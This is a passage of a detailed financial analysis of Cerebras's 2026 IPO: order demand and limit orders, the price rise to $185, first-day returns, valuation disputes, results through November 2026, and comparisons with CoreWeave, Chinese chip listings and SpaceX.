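An investor can be fairly confident that the technology works and that some customers want it. OpenAI uses Cerebras's machines for Codex-Spark, a coding model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second. *OpenAI's side chip* (Asplund, 2026) puts this at 13 times the speed of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the models differ, so the hardware accounts for only part of the gap.

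The value of such speed depends on the task. At 164 tokens a second, a chatbot already writes faster than anyone can read. But a coding agent that has to write 100,000 tokens would need about ten minutes at that speed, compared with 41 seconds at 2,457 tokens a second. The percentage of total time saved is smaller if the agent also runs tests or waits for a person to approve its work, because a faster chip does not shorten those steps.

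According to Burke, Feldman argues that fast inference will take over most of the market, and asks how large the market for slow search is. The analogy is weak because Google gave its users faster results without charging them more, whereas a buyer of AI computing may have to pay extra for speed and can choose a cheaper service for work that runs overnight. 3DTested reports that Nvidia is aiming for $45 per million tokens with the LPX and Rubin together. This target shows that Nvidia also expects some customers to pay for speed, but it is little evidence of how many will.

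Nvidia's entry makes it more likely that demand for fast inference will last, but less likely that Cerebras will capture it. Cerebras warns that AI computing could become a commodity once several products are fast enough for most uses, which would push prices down. Speed tests cannot settle this because they don't measure what buyers will pay. Better evidence would be customers renewing their contracts, or buying more at similar prices, after they have had the chance to try Nvidia's alternative. Investors did not have that evidence in May 2026, when the LPX was not yet in full production.

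## Investor demand, pricing and the first days of trading

Even without that evidence, investors ordered many times more stock than Cerebras was selling, and the offer price rose by more than half in nine days. The shares then gained another 68% on their first day of trading.

### Orders for 20 times the shares on offer

By 4 May, when the roadshow began, investors had signaled possible orders of more than $10 billion, according to Quartz's *AI chipmaker Cerebras is kicking off its IPO roadshow* (2026). That was about three times what Cerebras then hoped to raise. Four days later, Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Plan Raising IPO Price Range* (2026) reported orders for more than 20 times the shares available.

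Twenty times the 28 million shares then on offer is 560 million, more than two and a half times the number the whole company would have after listing. Investors cannot have wanted that many, but inflated orders can easily add up to such a total. Suppose that funds want 60 million shares in an offering of 30 million, but each expects to receive a tenth of what it asks for and so asks for ten times what it wants. Orders then total 600 million shares, or 20 times the offering, although real demand is only twice the supply. Each fund receives half of what it wanted, which gives it a reason to ask for even more next time.

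To gauge demand despite inflated orders, Morgan Stanley told institutions to state how many shares they wanted and the most they would pay, according to Bloomberg's *Cerebras Requires Limit Orders From IPO Buyers as Demand Grows* (2026). In many US offerings, funds order a number of shares at whatever price the banks set. These "limit orders" let the banks count how many shares funds would still order at $150 or $185. Funds can still ask for more shares than they want, but a fund that does so at a high price risks receiving the excess at that price.

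The method is unusual. *Initial Public Offerings*, a regularly updated set of statistics by the finance professor Jay Ritter (2025), lists five US offerings that used it between 2020 and 2022. The method does not guarantee an accurate price. Airbnb and DoorDash collected similar bids in December 2020, and their shares still rose 113% and 86% on the first day.

Neither Cerebras nor its banks published a list of who received shares, and the prospectus discloses only the small reserved portion. Large fund managers must report their quarter-end US holdings, but those reports do not separate shares bought in an offering from shares bought later on the market. So it is impossible to say how much of the stock went to funds that planned to keep it.

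### From $120 to $185

On Friday 8 May, according to Bloomberg, people familiar with the plans still expected a modest increase in the price range, to between $125 and $135. On Monday, Cerebras raised the range to between $150 and $160, and two days later it sold the shares at $185. The limit orders were probably one reason for the change, since they would have shown the banks how many investors were willing to pay well above $135.

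A rally in chip stocks probably helped too. w.media's *Cerebras Systems Inc’s IPO surges at US$ 185 per share* reported that Intel, AMD and Micron had each gained more than 80% in a month. Much of that month came before Cerebras set its first price range, so the rally better explains why Cerebras could ask for about $120 in early May, after selling shares privately at $89.01 in February, than why the price rose by another $65 in nine days. The first range may also have been deliberately set below the banks' estimate of the shares' value, since banks like to start with a price that attracts many orders and then raise it.

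### The first two days of trading

The shares opened at $350 on Thursday 14 May, 89% above the offer price. They reached $385 before a trading halt and closed at $311.07. On Friday they fell another 10% to $279.72, according to the Miami Herald's *Cerebras stock faces 10% drop reality check after massive IPO debut*, and ended their first week 51% above the offer price.

Returns depended on when an investor bought. A fund that received shares at $185 had gained 51% by Friday evening, while anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 20%. Jefferies' *2026 IPO Market Outlook* states that the shares "more than doubled" on their debut, but they traded above $370, twice the $185 price, for only part of the day. In the same document, Becky Steinthal, a banker at Jefferies, argues that a listing helps other companies more by performing well over time than by opening strongly.

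### What Cerebras gave up by selling at $185

Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, defines "money left on the table" as the gap between the offer price and the first closing price, multiplied by the number of shares offered. Cerebras offered 30 million shares and the gap was $126.07, so it left $3.78 billion on the table. The 72 US offerings that Ritter counts for 2024 left a combined $3.72 billion. At the first closing price of $311.07, Cerebras could have raised its $5.55 billion by selling 17.8 million shares instead of 30 million.

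This calculation overstates the loss because Cerebras could not have sold 30 million shares at $311.07. The closing price is what the day's last buyers paid for a small number of shares. To sell the whole offering at once, the banks would also have needed buyers who thought $311 was too much. By Friday's close the gap had shrunk to $2.84 billion. Some discount is also useful because investors want compensation for buying a stock that has never traded, and an offering that falls on its first day can damage a company's reputation.

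The loss was still probably large. If the banks could have sold all the shares at $250, for example, Cerebras would have received $1.95 billion more before fees. At the rate they charged, the banks would have earned about $46 million of that. But the funds that receive cheap shares also pay the banks for trading and other services all year. Tim Jenkinson, Howard Jones and Emmanuel Pezier wrote on a Columbia Law School blog in March 2026 that many companies preparing to list worry whether their underwriters are fully on their side.

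Owners rarely complain about the money they give up in an IPO. Tim Loughran and Ritter's *Why Don't Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table in IPOs?* (2002) suggests that this is because they learn about the loss just as they find out they are much richer than they expected. Cerebras fits this explanation well. Its existing owners held 185.1 million shares, which were worth $35.4 billion more at the first close than at $120, the middle of the first price range. The venture firm Benchmark had invested $268 million, and its stake was worth $3.2 billion at the offer price, according to Bloomberg's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026). Axios put the stake at $5.5 billion a day later. Benchmark's portion of the $3.78 billion left on the table was only about $300 million.

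### How unusual a 68% rise is

US offerings have gained an average of 19% on their first day. A minority of very large gains raises that average above the median, which is 7%. The table compares Cerebras with groups of offerings from Ritter's data, which leave out blank-check companies and very low-priced stocks.

| Group | Number of IPOs | Average first-day return |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1980–2025 | 9,343 | 19% |
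| Technology companies, 1980–2025 | 3,365 | 31% |
| Technology companies, 2025 | 31 | 33% |
| Offer price above the first range, 2020–2025 | about 190 | 51% |
| Offer price above the first range, 1999–2000 | about 370 | 122% |
| Cerebras | 1 | 68% |

Cerebras's first-day gain was strong but not extreme. Five of the 90 offerings in 2025, including Figma, at least doubled by their first close, as did 40 in 2020 and 2021 and 115 in 1999 alone, during the internet bubble. Cerebras stands out more for its size, because the same percentage gain on a typical offering involves far less money. The average offering since 1980 has left about $27 million on the table, and Cerebras left roughly 140 times as much.

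Offerings that price above their first range usually rise the most on their first day of trading. Kathleen Weiss Hanley documented this in *The Underpricing of Initial Public Offerings and the Partial Adjustment Phenomenon* (1993), using 1,430 US offerings from 1983 to 1987. When demand is strong, companies raise the offer price, but not by enough to remove the first-day gain. The usual explanation comes from a 1989 theory by Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt. Banks need investors to reveal that they would pay more, but investors have no reason to do so if it only raises the price they pay. The banks therefore raise the price only part of the way and reward investors who reveal strong interest with underpriced shares.

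Cerebras is a clear example of partial adjustment. The price rose by $191 from the $120 midpoint to the first close, and the higher offer price accounts for only $65 of that, or about a third. On the morning of the debut, the broker Alaric Securities (2026) argued that the higher offer price had already captured most of the first-day rise. The pattern across offerings since 2020 also undermines that argument, as those that priced above their range have gained 51% on average, compared with 21% for those that priced within it.

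### Why scarce shares trade at a higher price

The lock-up schedule in Cerebras's prospectus allowed at most about 40 million shares to trade before late June. Axios mistakenly reported a much larger release on the second day. Alaric Securities pointed out that the supply was even smaller in practice, because some buyers in the offering would hold their shares for the long term.

When investors disagree about what a stock is worth, a limited supply of shares raises the price because the most optimistic investors can buy them all. As a hypothetical example, suppose investors would hold 30 million shares at $311, and another 5 million for every $10 that the price fell. If 30 million more shares came onto the market, the price would have to fall by $60, to $251, for investors to buy them all. The actual effect could be much smaller or larger.

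Pessimists normally push a price down by selling. In a new listing, most of them own no shares, and those who want to bet against the stock must borrow shares, which is difficult and expensive when few are available. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that prices in such conditions reflect the views of optimists rather than the average investor. Cerebras's $67 billion valuation at the first close is therefore good evidence of strong demand from some investors, but weak evidence of what the market as a whole thought the company was worth.

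### The dispute over the valuation

Critics mostly compared the share price with Cerebras's revenue, since the company had no operating profit. Their multiples differ because they used different prices and share counts. The table divides the company's value by its 2025 revenue of $510 million.

| Share price | Multiple using 215.1 million outstanding shares | Multiple using 308.0 million fully diluted shares |
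|---|---|---|
| $185, the offer price | 78 | 112 |
| $350, the first trade | 148 | 211 |
| $311.07, the first close | 131 | 188 |
| $279.72, Friday's close | 118 | 169 |

According to the Miami Herald, The Wall Street Journal calculated a valuation multiple of 134 for Cerebras at the first close and put Nvidia's at roughly a fifth of that, or about 27. The Journal's multiple is close to the one based on outstanding shares, and the $67 billion valuation in SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026) is also close to the value of those shares. The Next Web's fully diluted valuation of $95 billion implies a multiple of about 186.

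Cerebras also compares poorly with Nvidia in other ways. Nvidia's revenue was growing by about 75% a year, nearly the same rate as Cerebras's in 2025, from a base hundreds of times larger. Nvidia also kept more than half its revenue as profit. The Miami Herald added that two customers in the United Arab Emirates supplied about 86% of Cerebras's 2025 revenue. Axios noted that Cerebras could have difficulty finding enough power for its planned data centers and that US voters increasingly supported halting data center construction, but thought buyers had ignored these concerns.

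The main defense of the price was Cerebras's backlog of $24.6 billion in contracted revenue. Barchart cited it in calling the reasons for such a valuation "well grounded", while acknowledging that the shares were trading at 118 times sales, which matches Friday's close. The backlog was 48 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue, so past revenue is a poor guide to the company's future size. But Cerebras expected to turn only about 15% of the backlog into revenue in 2026 and 2027 combined, an average of about $1.85 billion a year. At the first close, investors were paying 36 times that average, still more than Nvidia's multiple of past revenue. The backlog helps explain the price, but justifies it only if Cerebras delivers on time, at a good margin, and wins further large contracts.

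Other defenders cited demand for AI in general. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, one of the offering's underwriters, called the listing a watershed for technology stocks and said the AI build-out was only in its "third inning", according to the Miami Herald. Feldman told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had far more demand for their products than computing power to meet it. David Yakobovitch of DataPower Capital, which had invested in Cerebras a few months earlier, told Morningstar that the market had "very much underestimated" the company as an independent alternative to Nvidia.

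All three had a financial interest in the stock or in the offering's success, though that doesn't make them wrong. Feldman's point is also compatible with the critics' view, because a real shortage of computing power helps Cerebras sell its machines but doesn't determine whether the company is worth $40 billion or $95 billion. Snowflake's revenue, for example, has grown enormously since its 2020 listing, but according to the Miami Herald, investors who bought at its first-day close were still losing money in May 2026.

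### What usually happens in the next three years

Warnings about new listings often cite Ritter's research. The Miami Herald, for example, cited a finding that newly public companies trail similar companies by 3.6% a year over their first five years. That average includes many very small companies, which have done worst. In statistics Ritter published in 2025, companies with inflation-adjusted sales below $100 million trailed the market by 34 percentage points over three years, while larger ones trailed it by 3 points.

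The table gives average three-year returns for groups that resemble Cerebras more closely. The last column compares the return from the first close with the US market's return over the same period.

| Group | Number of IPOs | Return from offer price | Return from first close | Difference from market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1980–2023 | 9,181 | 37% | 19% | −20 points |
| Technology companies | 3,320 | 50% | 22% | −13 points |
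| Venture-backed, sales above $100 million | 1,029 | 81% | 51% | +12 points |
| Loss-making technology companies, sales above $100 million, without 1999–2000 | 417 | 72% | 41% | +11 points |

Shares in companies like Cerebras have therefore done better than the usual warnings suggest, even for investors who bought at the first close. But the bottom row leaves out the internet bubble, when shares in newly listed venture-backed companies lost an average of 62% over the three years after their first close (1999 and 2000 listings). Whether Cerebras belongs in the bottom row depends on whether AI stocks were in a bubble in 2026. The table also doesn't group companies by share price relative to sales, and critics' main complaint about Cerebras was that its shares were expensive by that measure.

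Results also vary widely around the average. Ritter's data include 3,876 companies with sales of at least $100 million that listed between 1975 and 2020. Over the three years from the first close, 47% lost money for investors and about a quarter lost more than half their value, while 9% at least tripled. A few big winners account for much of the average gain. By this record, an investor who bought Cerebras at $311 had roughly even odds of a profit, while those who received shares at $185 started with a large gain.

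### Fervo and the week's other listings

The geothermal company Fervo listed in the same week, and comparing the two listings helps show whether investors wanted AI chips in particular. Fervo raised $1.89 billion, and by Friday its shares were 52% above their offer price, a gain one percentage point larger than Cerebras's, according to Renaissance Capital. Fervo did not expect its first commercial plant to start operating until late 2026, so its buyers were also paying for future growth.

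Demand was stronger for Cerebras than for Fervo, although their shares had similar returns. Fervo set its offer price 20% above the middle of its range, while Cerebras set its price 54% above. Measured from those midpoints, Fervo's shares were up about 82% by Friday and Cerebras's about 133%. The returns were similar because more of Cerebras's increase was already in its offer price. Fervo's shares rose about another 13% after their first close, while Cerebras's fell.

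Investors were therefore interested in more than chips, but the demand for Fervo's shares isn't evidence that they would have been as eager without AI. Data centers need a lot of electricity, and many investors probably bought Fervo as another way to invest in data center construction. EagleRock Land, which earns fees from oil and gas land in Texas and New Mexico, is a better example of demand beyond AI, and its shares gained 16% by Friday. Shares in the ambulance operator GMR Solutions fell 11%, even though the company had priced them 36% below the middle of its range.

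A link to AI did not guarantee a successful listing. VIDA Global, which develops software for AI agents, priced below its range and fell 37% on its first day, though it raised only $15 million. Blackstone's data center trust raised $1.75 billion and ended the week up 1%. That small gain is weak evidence of low demand, because the trust was newly formed and its market value equaled the cash it had just raised, so investors had little reason to pay more.

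## Results and share price from June to December 2026

Cerebras reported results for three quarters between June and November. It had forecast core revenue, its adjusted measure, for two of them, and exceeded the forecast by 7% or 8% each time. The shares nevertheless closed at $99.56 on 30 November, 46% below the offer price.

### Three quarters of results

Cerebras published its first results as a listed company on 23 June (Cerebras, 2026) and its second-quarter results on 12 August (Cerebras, 2026). The third-quarter figures, released on 12 November, come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) and Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

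| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware revenue | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| Cloud and other services revenue | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| **Total revenue** | **193.4** | **180.1** | **210.8** |
| Growth from a year earlier | 94% | 74% | 55% |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| Growth from a year earlier | 92% | 103% | 70% |
| Gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
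| Stock pay | 9.6 | 377.0 | 155.1 |
| Operating loss | 15.0 | 477.2 | about 224 |

Cloud and other services grew from 43% of revenue to 67% in six months. Hardware revenue was lower than a year earlier in both the second and third quarters.

The second-quarter loss is less alarming than it looks because Cerebras had disclosed most of it in its prospectus. The company had said it would record $370.9 million of stock pay once it listed, and the actual figure for the quarter was $377.0 million. The third quarter is more of a concern because stock pay still equaled nearly three-quarters of revenue after that catch-up charge was over. Cerebras's core operating loss, which excludes stock pay and the cost of customers' warrants, was only about $32 million that quarter.

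Press accounts disagreed about whether third-quarter revenue beat expectations. 24/7 Wall St. reported a narrow miss, comparing revenue of $210.8 million with analysts' forecast of $214.7 million. Wheatley (*Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, 2026) reported a comfortable beat, using core revenue of $230.9 million and the same forecast. Wheatley's comparison is almost certainly right, because Cerebras had forecast core revenue of $214 million to $216 million and analysts usually forecast the same measure as the company.

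### Why third-quarter revenue has two figures

To calculate core revenue, Cerebras takes revenue under standard accounting rules, subtracts "pass-through" revenue (the data center costs it bills to customers), and adds back the value of customers' warrants. The third-quarter difference breaks down as follows, in millions of dollars. The pass-through figure and the split of the warrants are inferred from the published totals, assuming that all pass-through revenue belongs to the cloud business, as it did in the second quarter.

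| | Hardware | Cloud and other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue under accounting rules | 68.9 | 141.9 | 210.8 |
| Remove pass-through revenue | 0 | −16.3 | −16.3 |
| Add back customer warrants | +17.1 | +19.3 | +36.4 |
| **Core revenue** | **86.0** | **144.9** | **230.9** |

Neither adjustment applied in the third quarter of 2025, so both growth rates start from the same $135.8 million.

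Cerebras has good reason to exclude pass-through revenue, which earns almost no profit and is a weak indicator of demand. Adding back the warrant deduction is harder to justify, because the warrants are a discount that the other shareholders pay for. Cerebras argues that the deduction is a non-cash accounting item that does not reflect its prices or volumes. An investor who excluded pass-through revenue but kept the warrant deduction would count $194.5 million of revenue, up 43%, which is less than either published figure.

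These deductions will continue for years. Cerebras records as an asset the value of warrants that it has yet to deduct from revenue. That asset grew from $152 million at the end of 2025 to $1.13 billion at the end of June. Most of the increase probably comes from OpenAI's warrant.

### Gross margin and the shortage of data centers

In June, Cerebras forecast that its core gross margin would fall from 46.5% to between 36% and 38% in the second quarter. It could not find enough data center space for its machines. The Next Web reported that Feldman called it "a grand irony" that buildings were the limit after so much invention by Cerebras and Nvidia. Cerebras was renting back some systems it had sold to a customer while it rushed to open its own sites. Komin, the finance chief, expected these costs to take 10 to 15 percentage points off margins in 2026.

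The core margin for the second quarter was 40.6%, better than forecast. The margin under accounting rules was only 14%, mainly because the warrants reduced revenue by $44.3 million and stock pay added $15.4 million to direct costs. The shortage still raised costs. Excluding warrants, stock pay and pass-through items, cloud revenue rose 60% from the first quarter to the second, while the direct cost of providing cloud services roughly doubled, from $37.6 million to $74.4 million.

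Warrants also account for much of the gap between the third-quarter margin of 20% and the 35.7% analysts had expected. Adding the warrants back and removing pass-through revenue raises the margin to about 34%, before any adjustment for stock pay. Analysts had probably forecast core margin, as they had forecast core revenue.

Cerebras responded to the shortage by signing for more data center space. In August it had more than 600 megawatts running or due by the end of 2027, and in November it had 700. It spent $417 million on equipment in the second quarter, more than in all of 2025. It held $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but Feldman told analysts in November that the company was looking at ways to raise more money, according to Wheatley.

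Hardware sales avoid the problem because the buyer supplies the building. Feldman argued that long waits for GPUs were creating an opening for these sales. Core hardware revenue in the third quarter beat analysts' forecast by a third but was 11% lower than a year earlier.

### The forecasts and the backlog

Cerebras raised its forecast of core revenue for 2026 twice, from $855–865 million in June to $880–890 million in August and $940–960 million in November. The November forecast depends heavily on the fourth quarter, for which Cerebras predicted revenue of $310–330 million, compared with the $271.2 million analysts had expected. The bottom of that range is a third higher than its third-quarter revenue.

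Feldman expects revenue to triple in 2027. Tripling the midpoint of the 2026 forecast gives about $2.85 billion, which brings the total for the two years to $3.8 billion. Before listing, Cerebras had expected to turn about 15% of its $24.6 billion backlog, or $3.7 billion, into revenue over the same two years.

The close match suggests that Cerebras has not cut or delayed its overall plan since April. It isn't evidence that the plan is realistic, because the same managers produced both numbers, probably from the same delivery schedule. The numbers also measure different things, because core revenue adds back warrants and includes sales that were never in the backlog.

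If Cerebras delivers the full 15%, a two-year total of $3.8 billion leaves only about $100 million for everything else, including customers who signed in 2026 and those who pay by the token. Either some of the backlog will be delivered after 2027 or the forecast is cautious. Cerebras's record of beating its forecasts suggests the forecast is cautious, but that record covers only two quarters, and neither required growth on this scale.

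Cerebras reported $584 million of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, about 16% of the $3.7 billion. To reach the full amount, it would have to average about $620 million a quarter over the remaining five quarters, nearly three times its third-quarter revenue.

### Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI

Cerebras announced an agreement with Microsoft alongside its November results but gave few details. The deal could bring in revenue from the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Oracle is adding Cerebras's inference service to its cloud and expects to offer it in 2027. Neither agreement therefore adds much to 2026 revenue, but both could reduce Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI and Abu Dhabi.

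Wheatley doubted that the new agreements were large, because the backlog had grown only from about $25 billion to $26 billion in the third quarter. That growth doesn't indicate the size of the Microsoft agreement, which should not be in the third-quarter backlog. Feldman said the companies had signed it about a month before the results, which puts it after the quarter ended on 30 September.

The backlog does support Wheatley's doubts about business signed earlier. It rose by $1.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, to $26.1 billion. Since Cerebras also delivered up to $584 million of the backlog, new contracts probably added between $1.5 billion and $2.1 billion. These contracts include cloud agreements with the AI coding companies Cognition and Lovable. That is a large amount for a company of this size but small beside OpenAI's commitment of more than $20 billion.

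Nothing in the backlog suggests that OpenAI had reduced that commitment by September. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion in January. The loan's balance fell from $983 million in March to $918 million in June, even though interest was building up and the cash flow statement lists no repayment. Cerebras was probably repaying it with computing instead of money. If so, some of OpenAI's purchases bring in revenue but no new cash. Cerebras had to repay $736 million of the loan within a year.

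### The share price

The shares fell after each of the first two reports. Wheatley reported a drop on the evening of 23 June. In August the shares lost nearly 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations*. Investors had reasons to sell besides the missed earnings cited in the headline. Hardware revenue had halved in three months, and Cerebras forecast that core revenue would grow only 2% or 3% in the next quarter.

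Around the start of October, Cerebras's share price fell below $185 after a report that a fast OpenAI service ran on Nvidia chips. Much of the case for the stock was that OpenAI needed Cerebras for speed, and this gave investors reason to think that Nvidia could do some of the same work. The report did not mean that OpenAI had stopped using Cerebras, which was already running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second in August.

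| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with $185 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May, close | $311.07 | +68% |
| 15 May, close | $279.72 | +51% |
| 6 November, close | about $90 | −51% |
| 11 November, close | about $102 | −45% |
| About 13 November | $108.72 | −41% |
| 27 November, close | $94.24 | −49% |
| 30 November, close | $99.56 | −46% |
| 1 December, 10:40 a.m. | $126.11 | −32% |

EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026) gives the percentages used to calculate the first two November prices. At about $90, the shares were worth roughly what Tiger Global had paid in February.

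After the results on 12 November, the shares rose 17% to 18% in evening trading, when few people trade and prices move easily. InTickers' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis*, dated 15 November, used a price of $108.72, only about 7% above the close on 11 November. By 27 November the shares were below their pre-results price, according to closing prices in EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026).

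On 1 December, Cerebras and Nvidia announced a multiyear partnership in which Nvidia's systems will process prompts and Cerebras's will generate the answers. Cerebras had already arranged a similar division of work with Amazon and AMD. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) collects reports of gains from 19% to 27%, which probably differ because the price moved during the day. Nvidia already had its own product for fast decoding, the Groq 3 LPX, so its decision to work with Cerebras counts in favor of the wafer. The partnership also gives Cerebras another partner that could later replace it.

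### How much insiders' selling explains

Cerebras's lock-up released up to 171 million shares between May and the end of October, and the rest by 9 November. The dates only partly support insider selling as the cause of the falling price. In both June and August, the shares dropped on the evening of the results, two trading days before the releases tied to those results, when most insiders could not yet sell. Other investors may have sold early because they knew the releases were coming.

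The final lock-up release is the clearest evidence against blaming insider selling. It came on 9 November, three days before the third-quarter results. Between the closes on 6 and 11 November, Cerebras's shares rose 12.7% while Nvidia's fell 6.9%.

Research on other companies suggests that the release of locked-up shares usually has a small effect on the share price. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka's *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001) examined 1,948 lock-ups and found that prices fell about 1.5% more than expected over the three days around expiry. The drop was larger at companies backed by venture capital, as Cerebras was.

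As a rough estimate, if each of the three releases between 30 September and 28 October lowered the price by 3%, twice the average in the study, together they would have lowered it by about 9%. Chip stocks were also falling, and by 6 November Nvidia was about 24% below its October peak. Together, the two effects would have taken Cerebras from $185 to about $129, but it fell to about $90. News about the company, including the report on OpenAI, probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. Some of it may only reflect Cerebras's shares reacting more strongly than Nvidia's when investors turn against AI.

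The releases could have affected the price more than this calculation shows. The supply of shares grew several times over, which ended the scarcity that had supported the price in May. That could lower the price gradually over months, and a study of three-day price changes would miss most of that decline.

### The warnings in the prospectus

Cerebras warned in April of lower margins and gross profit, and gross profit fell from $86.2 million in the first quarter to $25.6 million in the second. Much of that drop was due to accounting, since core gross profit, the company's preferred measure, fell only from $89.1 million to $85.2 million. But that decline came even though core revenue grew 10%.

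The warning about TSMC has not come true so far. Cerebras said in August that it had secured the wafers it needed for continued growth and that its design avoided several parts then in short supply, including HBM. That is the company's own account, and it will need far more wafers in 2027 than in 2026.

It is too early to say whether Cerebras can reduce its dependence on a few buyers. Its August results still listed OpenAI, G42, the university in Abu Dhabi and Amazon as the customers whose loss could hurt it most, and the Microsoft and Oracle agreements had not yet produced revenue. It is also too early to judge the warning that fast inference could become a commodity. The October report and the fall in the share price show that investors took the threat from Nvidia seriously, not that Cerebras had to cut its prices. Cloud margins would be better evidence of price cuts, once the cost of opening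 new data centers no longer obscures them.

InTickers expects Cerebras to publish its next results around 12 February 2027. They should show whether the company achieved the large increase it forecast for the fourth quarter, and should include the first backlog figure that could count orders from Microsoft.

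## Other AI listings before and after Cerebras

CoreWeave had tested US demand for AI shares a year before Cerebras, and SpaceX and Anthropic followed Cerebras with the two largest IPOs on record. First-day gains were a poor predictor of later returns. CoreWeave's shares closed their first day of trading at the offer price and had nearly tripled by May 2026. Cerebras had the largest first-day gain of the four companies and the worst return since.

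| | CoreWeave | Cerebras | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 28 March 2025 | 14 May 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Raised, without over-allotment | $1.5 billion | $5.55 billion | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Offer price against middle of first range | −22% | +54% | no range | +12% |
| First-day return | 0% | +68% | +19% | +17% |
| Latest price found, against offer price | +185% (mid-May 2026) | −32% (1 December) | slightly below (20 November) | +28% (30 November) |
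| Main customers | Microsoft | Two Abu Dhabi buyers in 2025, OpenAI in the backlog | Satellite internet subscribers | Businesses |
| Voting control | Founders, through ten-vote shares | No controlling shareholder | Elon Musk, about 82% of votes | Founders' company on most matters, a trust for most board seats |

The Cerebras price includes the jump after its partnership with Nvidia. The CoreWeave figure is older than the rest and probably too high. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on 4 December alone, as EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026) reported.

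### CoreWeave, the earlier test

In March 2025, CoreWeave planned to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each, which would have raised about $2.5 billion at the middle of the range. Investors were wary of its debts and its dependence on Microsoft, which had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. It sold 37.5 million shares at $40 instead. Nvidia, already a supplier, customer and shareholder, bought about $250 million of the stock, or a sixth of the offering.

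Demand for AI shares looked weak the week CoreWeave listed, yet its share price had passed $180 by June 2025. The shares then lost much of that gain but were still far above the offer price when Cerebras listed.

The Next Web called CoreWeave the closest precedent for Cerebras, but noted that CoreWeave sells cloud computing while Cerebras makes chips. That difference has since narrowed, as cloud and other services supplied two-thirds of Cerebras's revenue by the third quarter of 2026. A more lasting difference is that CoreWeave fills its data centers with Nvidia's chips. Its success was therefore evidence that investors would back AI computing companies, but not that they would back a rival to Nvidia.

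### Chinese chip designers

Several dedicated AI chip companies listed in China in the months before Cerebras did. The Next Web's description of Cerebras as the first such company to list since the generative AI boom began is therefore true only outside China.

| Company | Exchange and first day | Raised | First-day return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Shanghai, 5 December 2025 | 8.0 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) | +425% |
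| MetaX | Shanghai, 17 December 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan ($0.6 billion) | +693% |
| Biren | Hong Kong, 2 January 2026 | HK$5.6 billion ($0.7 billion) | +76% |

All three compete with Nvidia by designing GPUs, the type of chip it sells. Moore Threads was worth about $40 billion at the close of its first trading day, roughly the value of Cerebras's outstanding shares at the offer price. Moore Threads had revenue of about $60 million in 2024, a fifth of Cerebras's that year.

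The Shanghai returns are hard to compare with American ones. Chinese regulators have long pressed companies to price new shares cheaply, and small investors apply for them in huge numbers, so very large first-day gains are common there. Companies listing in Hong Kong set prices much as they do in New York, with a price range and an order book open to foreign funds. Biren priced at the top of its range and rose 76%, close to Cerebras's gain.

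Investors in China also had a reason to buy shares in local chip designers that didn't apply to Cerebras. US export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of the country and Beijing wanted domestic replacements, so a local designer could expect customers even if its chips were worse than Nvidia's. The Chinese listings show strong investor demand for AI chip companies other than Nvidia, in a market where governments had removed much of Nvidia's advantage.

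MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers of AI models, listed in Hong Kong in the same month as Biren, ten months before Anthropic. Each raised around $600 million. MiniMax's shares doubled on their first day and Zhipu's rose 13%, so AI companies had different first-day results even when they listed in the same city and week.

### SpaceX

Elon Musk confirmed in December 2025 that SpaceX would go public, after refusing for years. The company absorbed xAI in February 2026, published its prospectus on 20 May and began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June. It sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each for $75 billion, at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. The over-allotment option lifted the total to about $86 billion.

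SpaceX announced a fixed price of $135 a share before its roadshow instead of a price range, so it had no price revision to compare with Cerebras's. Its banks accepted a fee of about 0.66%, compared with 2.35% for Cerebras. The shares closed at $161 on the first day. By Ritter's measure of money left on the table, SpaceX gave up $14.4 billion, nearly four times as much as Cerebras, although its first-day percentage gain was much smaller.

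Buyers of SpaceX shares got a stake in a rocket business, a satellite internet business and an AI business. In 2025 satellite internet brought in $11.4 billion of SpaceX's $18.7 billion in revenue and was the only one of the three to make a profit. Rockets brought in $4.1 billion and AI $3.2 billion, or 17% of the total. Bloomberg Intelligence had forecast revenue of under $1 billion for xAI in 2026. The AI segment was already well above that in 2025, probably because it includes advertising on the social network X.

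AI mattered to the price of SpaceX's shares. In its prospectus, SpaceX estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion and attributed about nine-tenths of it to AI. Anthropic had agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing at a data center in Memphis, and Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month. Together the contracts come to $26 billion a year, more than all of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, though both have 90-day termination clauses. The data centers run on Nvidia GPUs, so a large part of SpaceX's AI revenue would come from the business CoreWeave is in. An investor who bought the shares for that reason was betting on demand for Nvidia's hardware.

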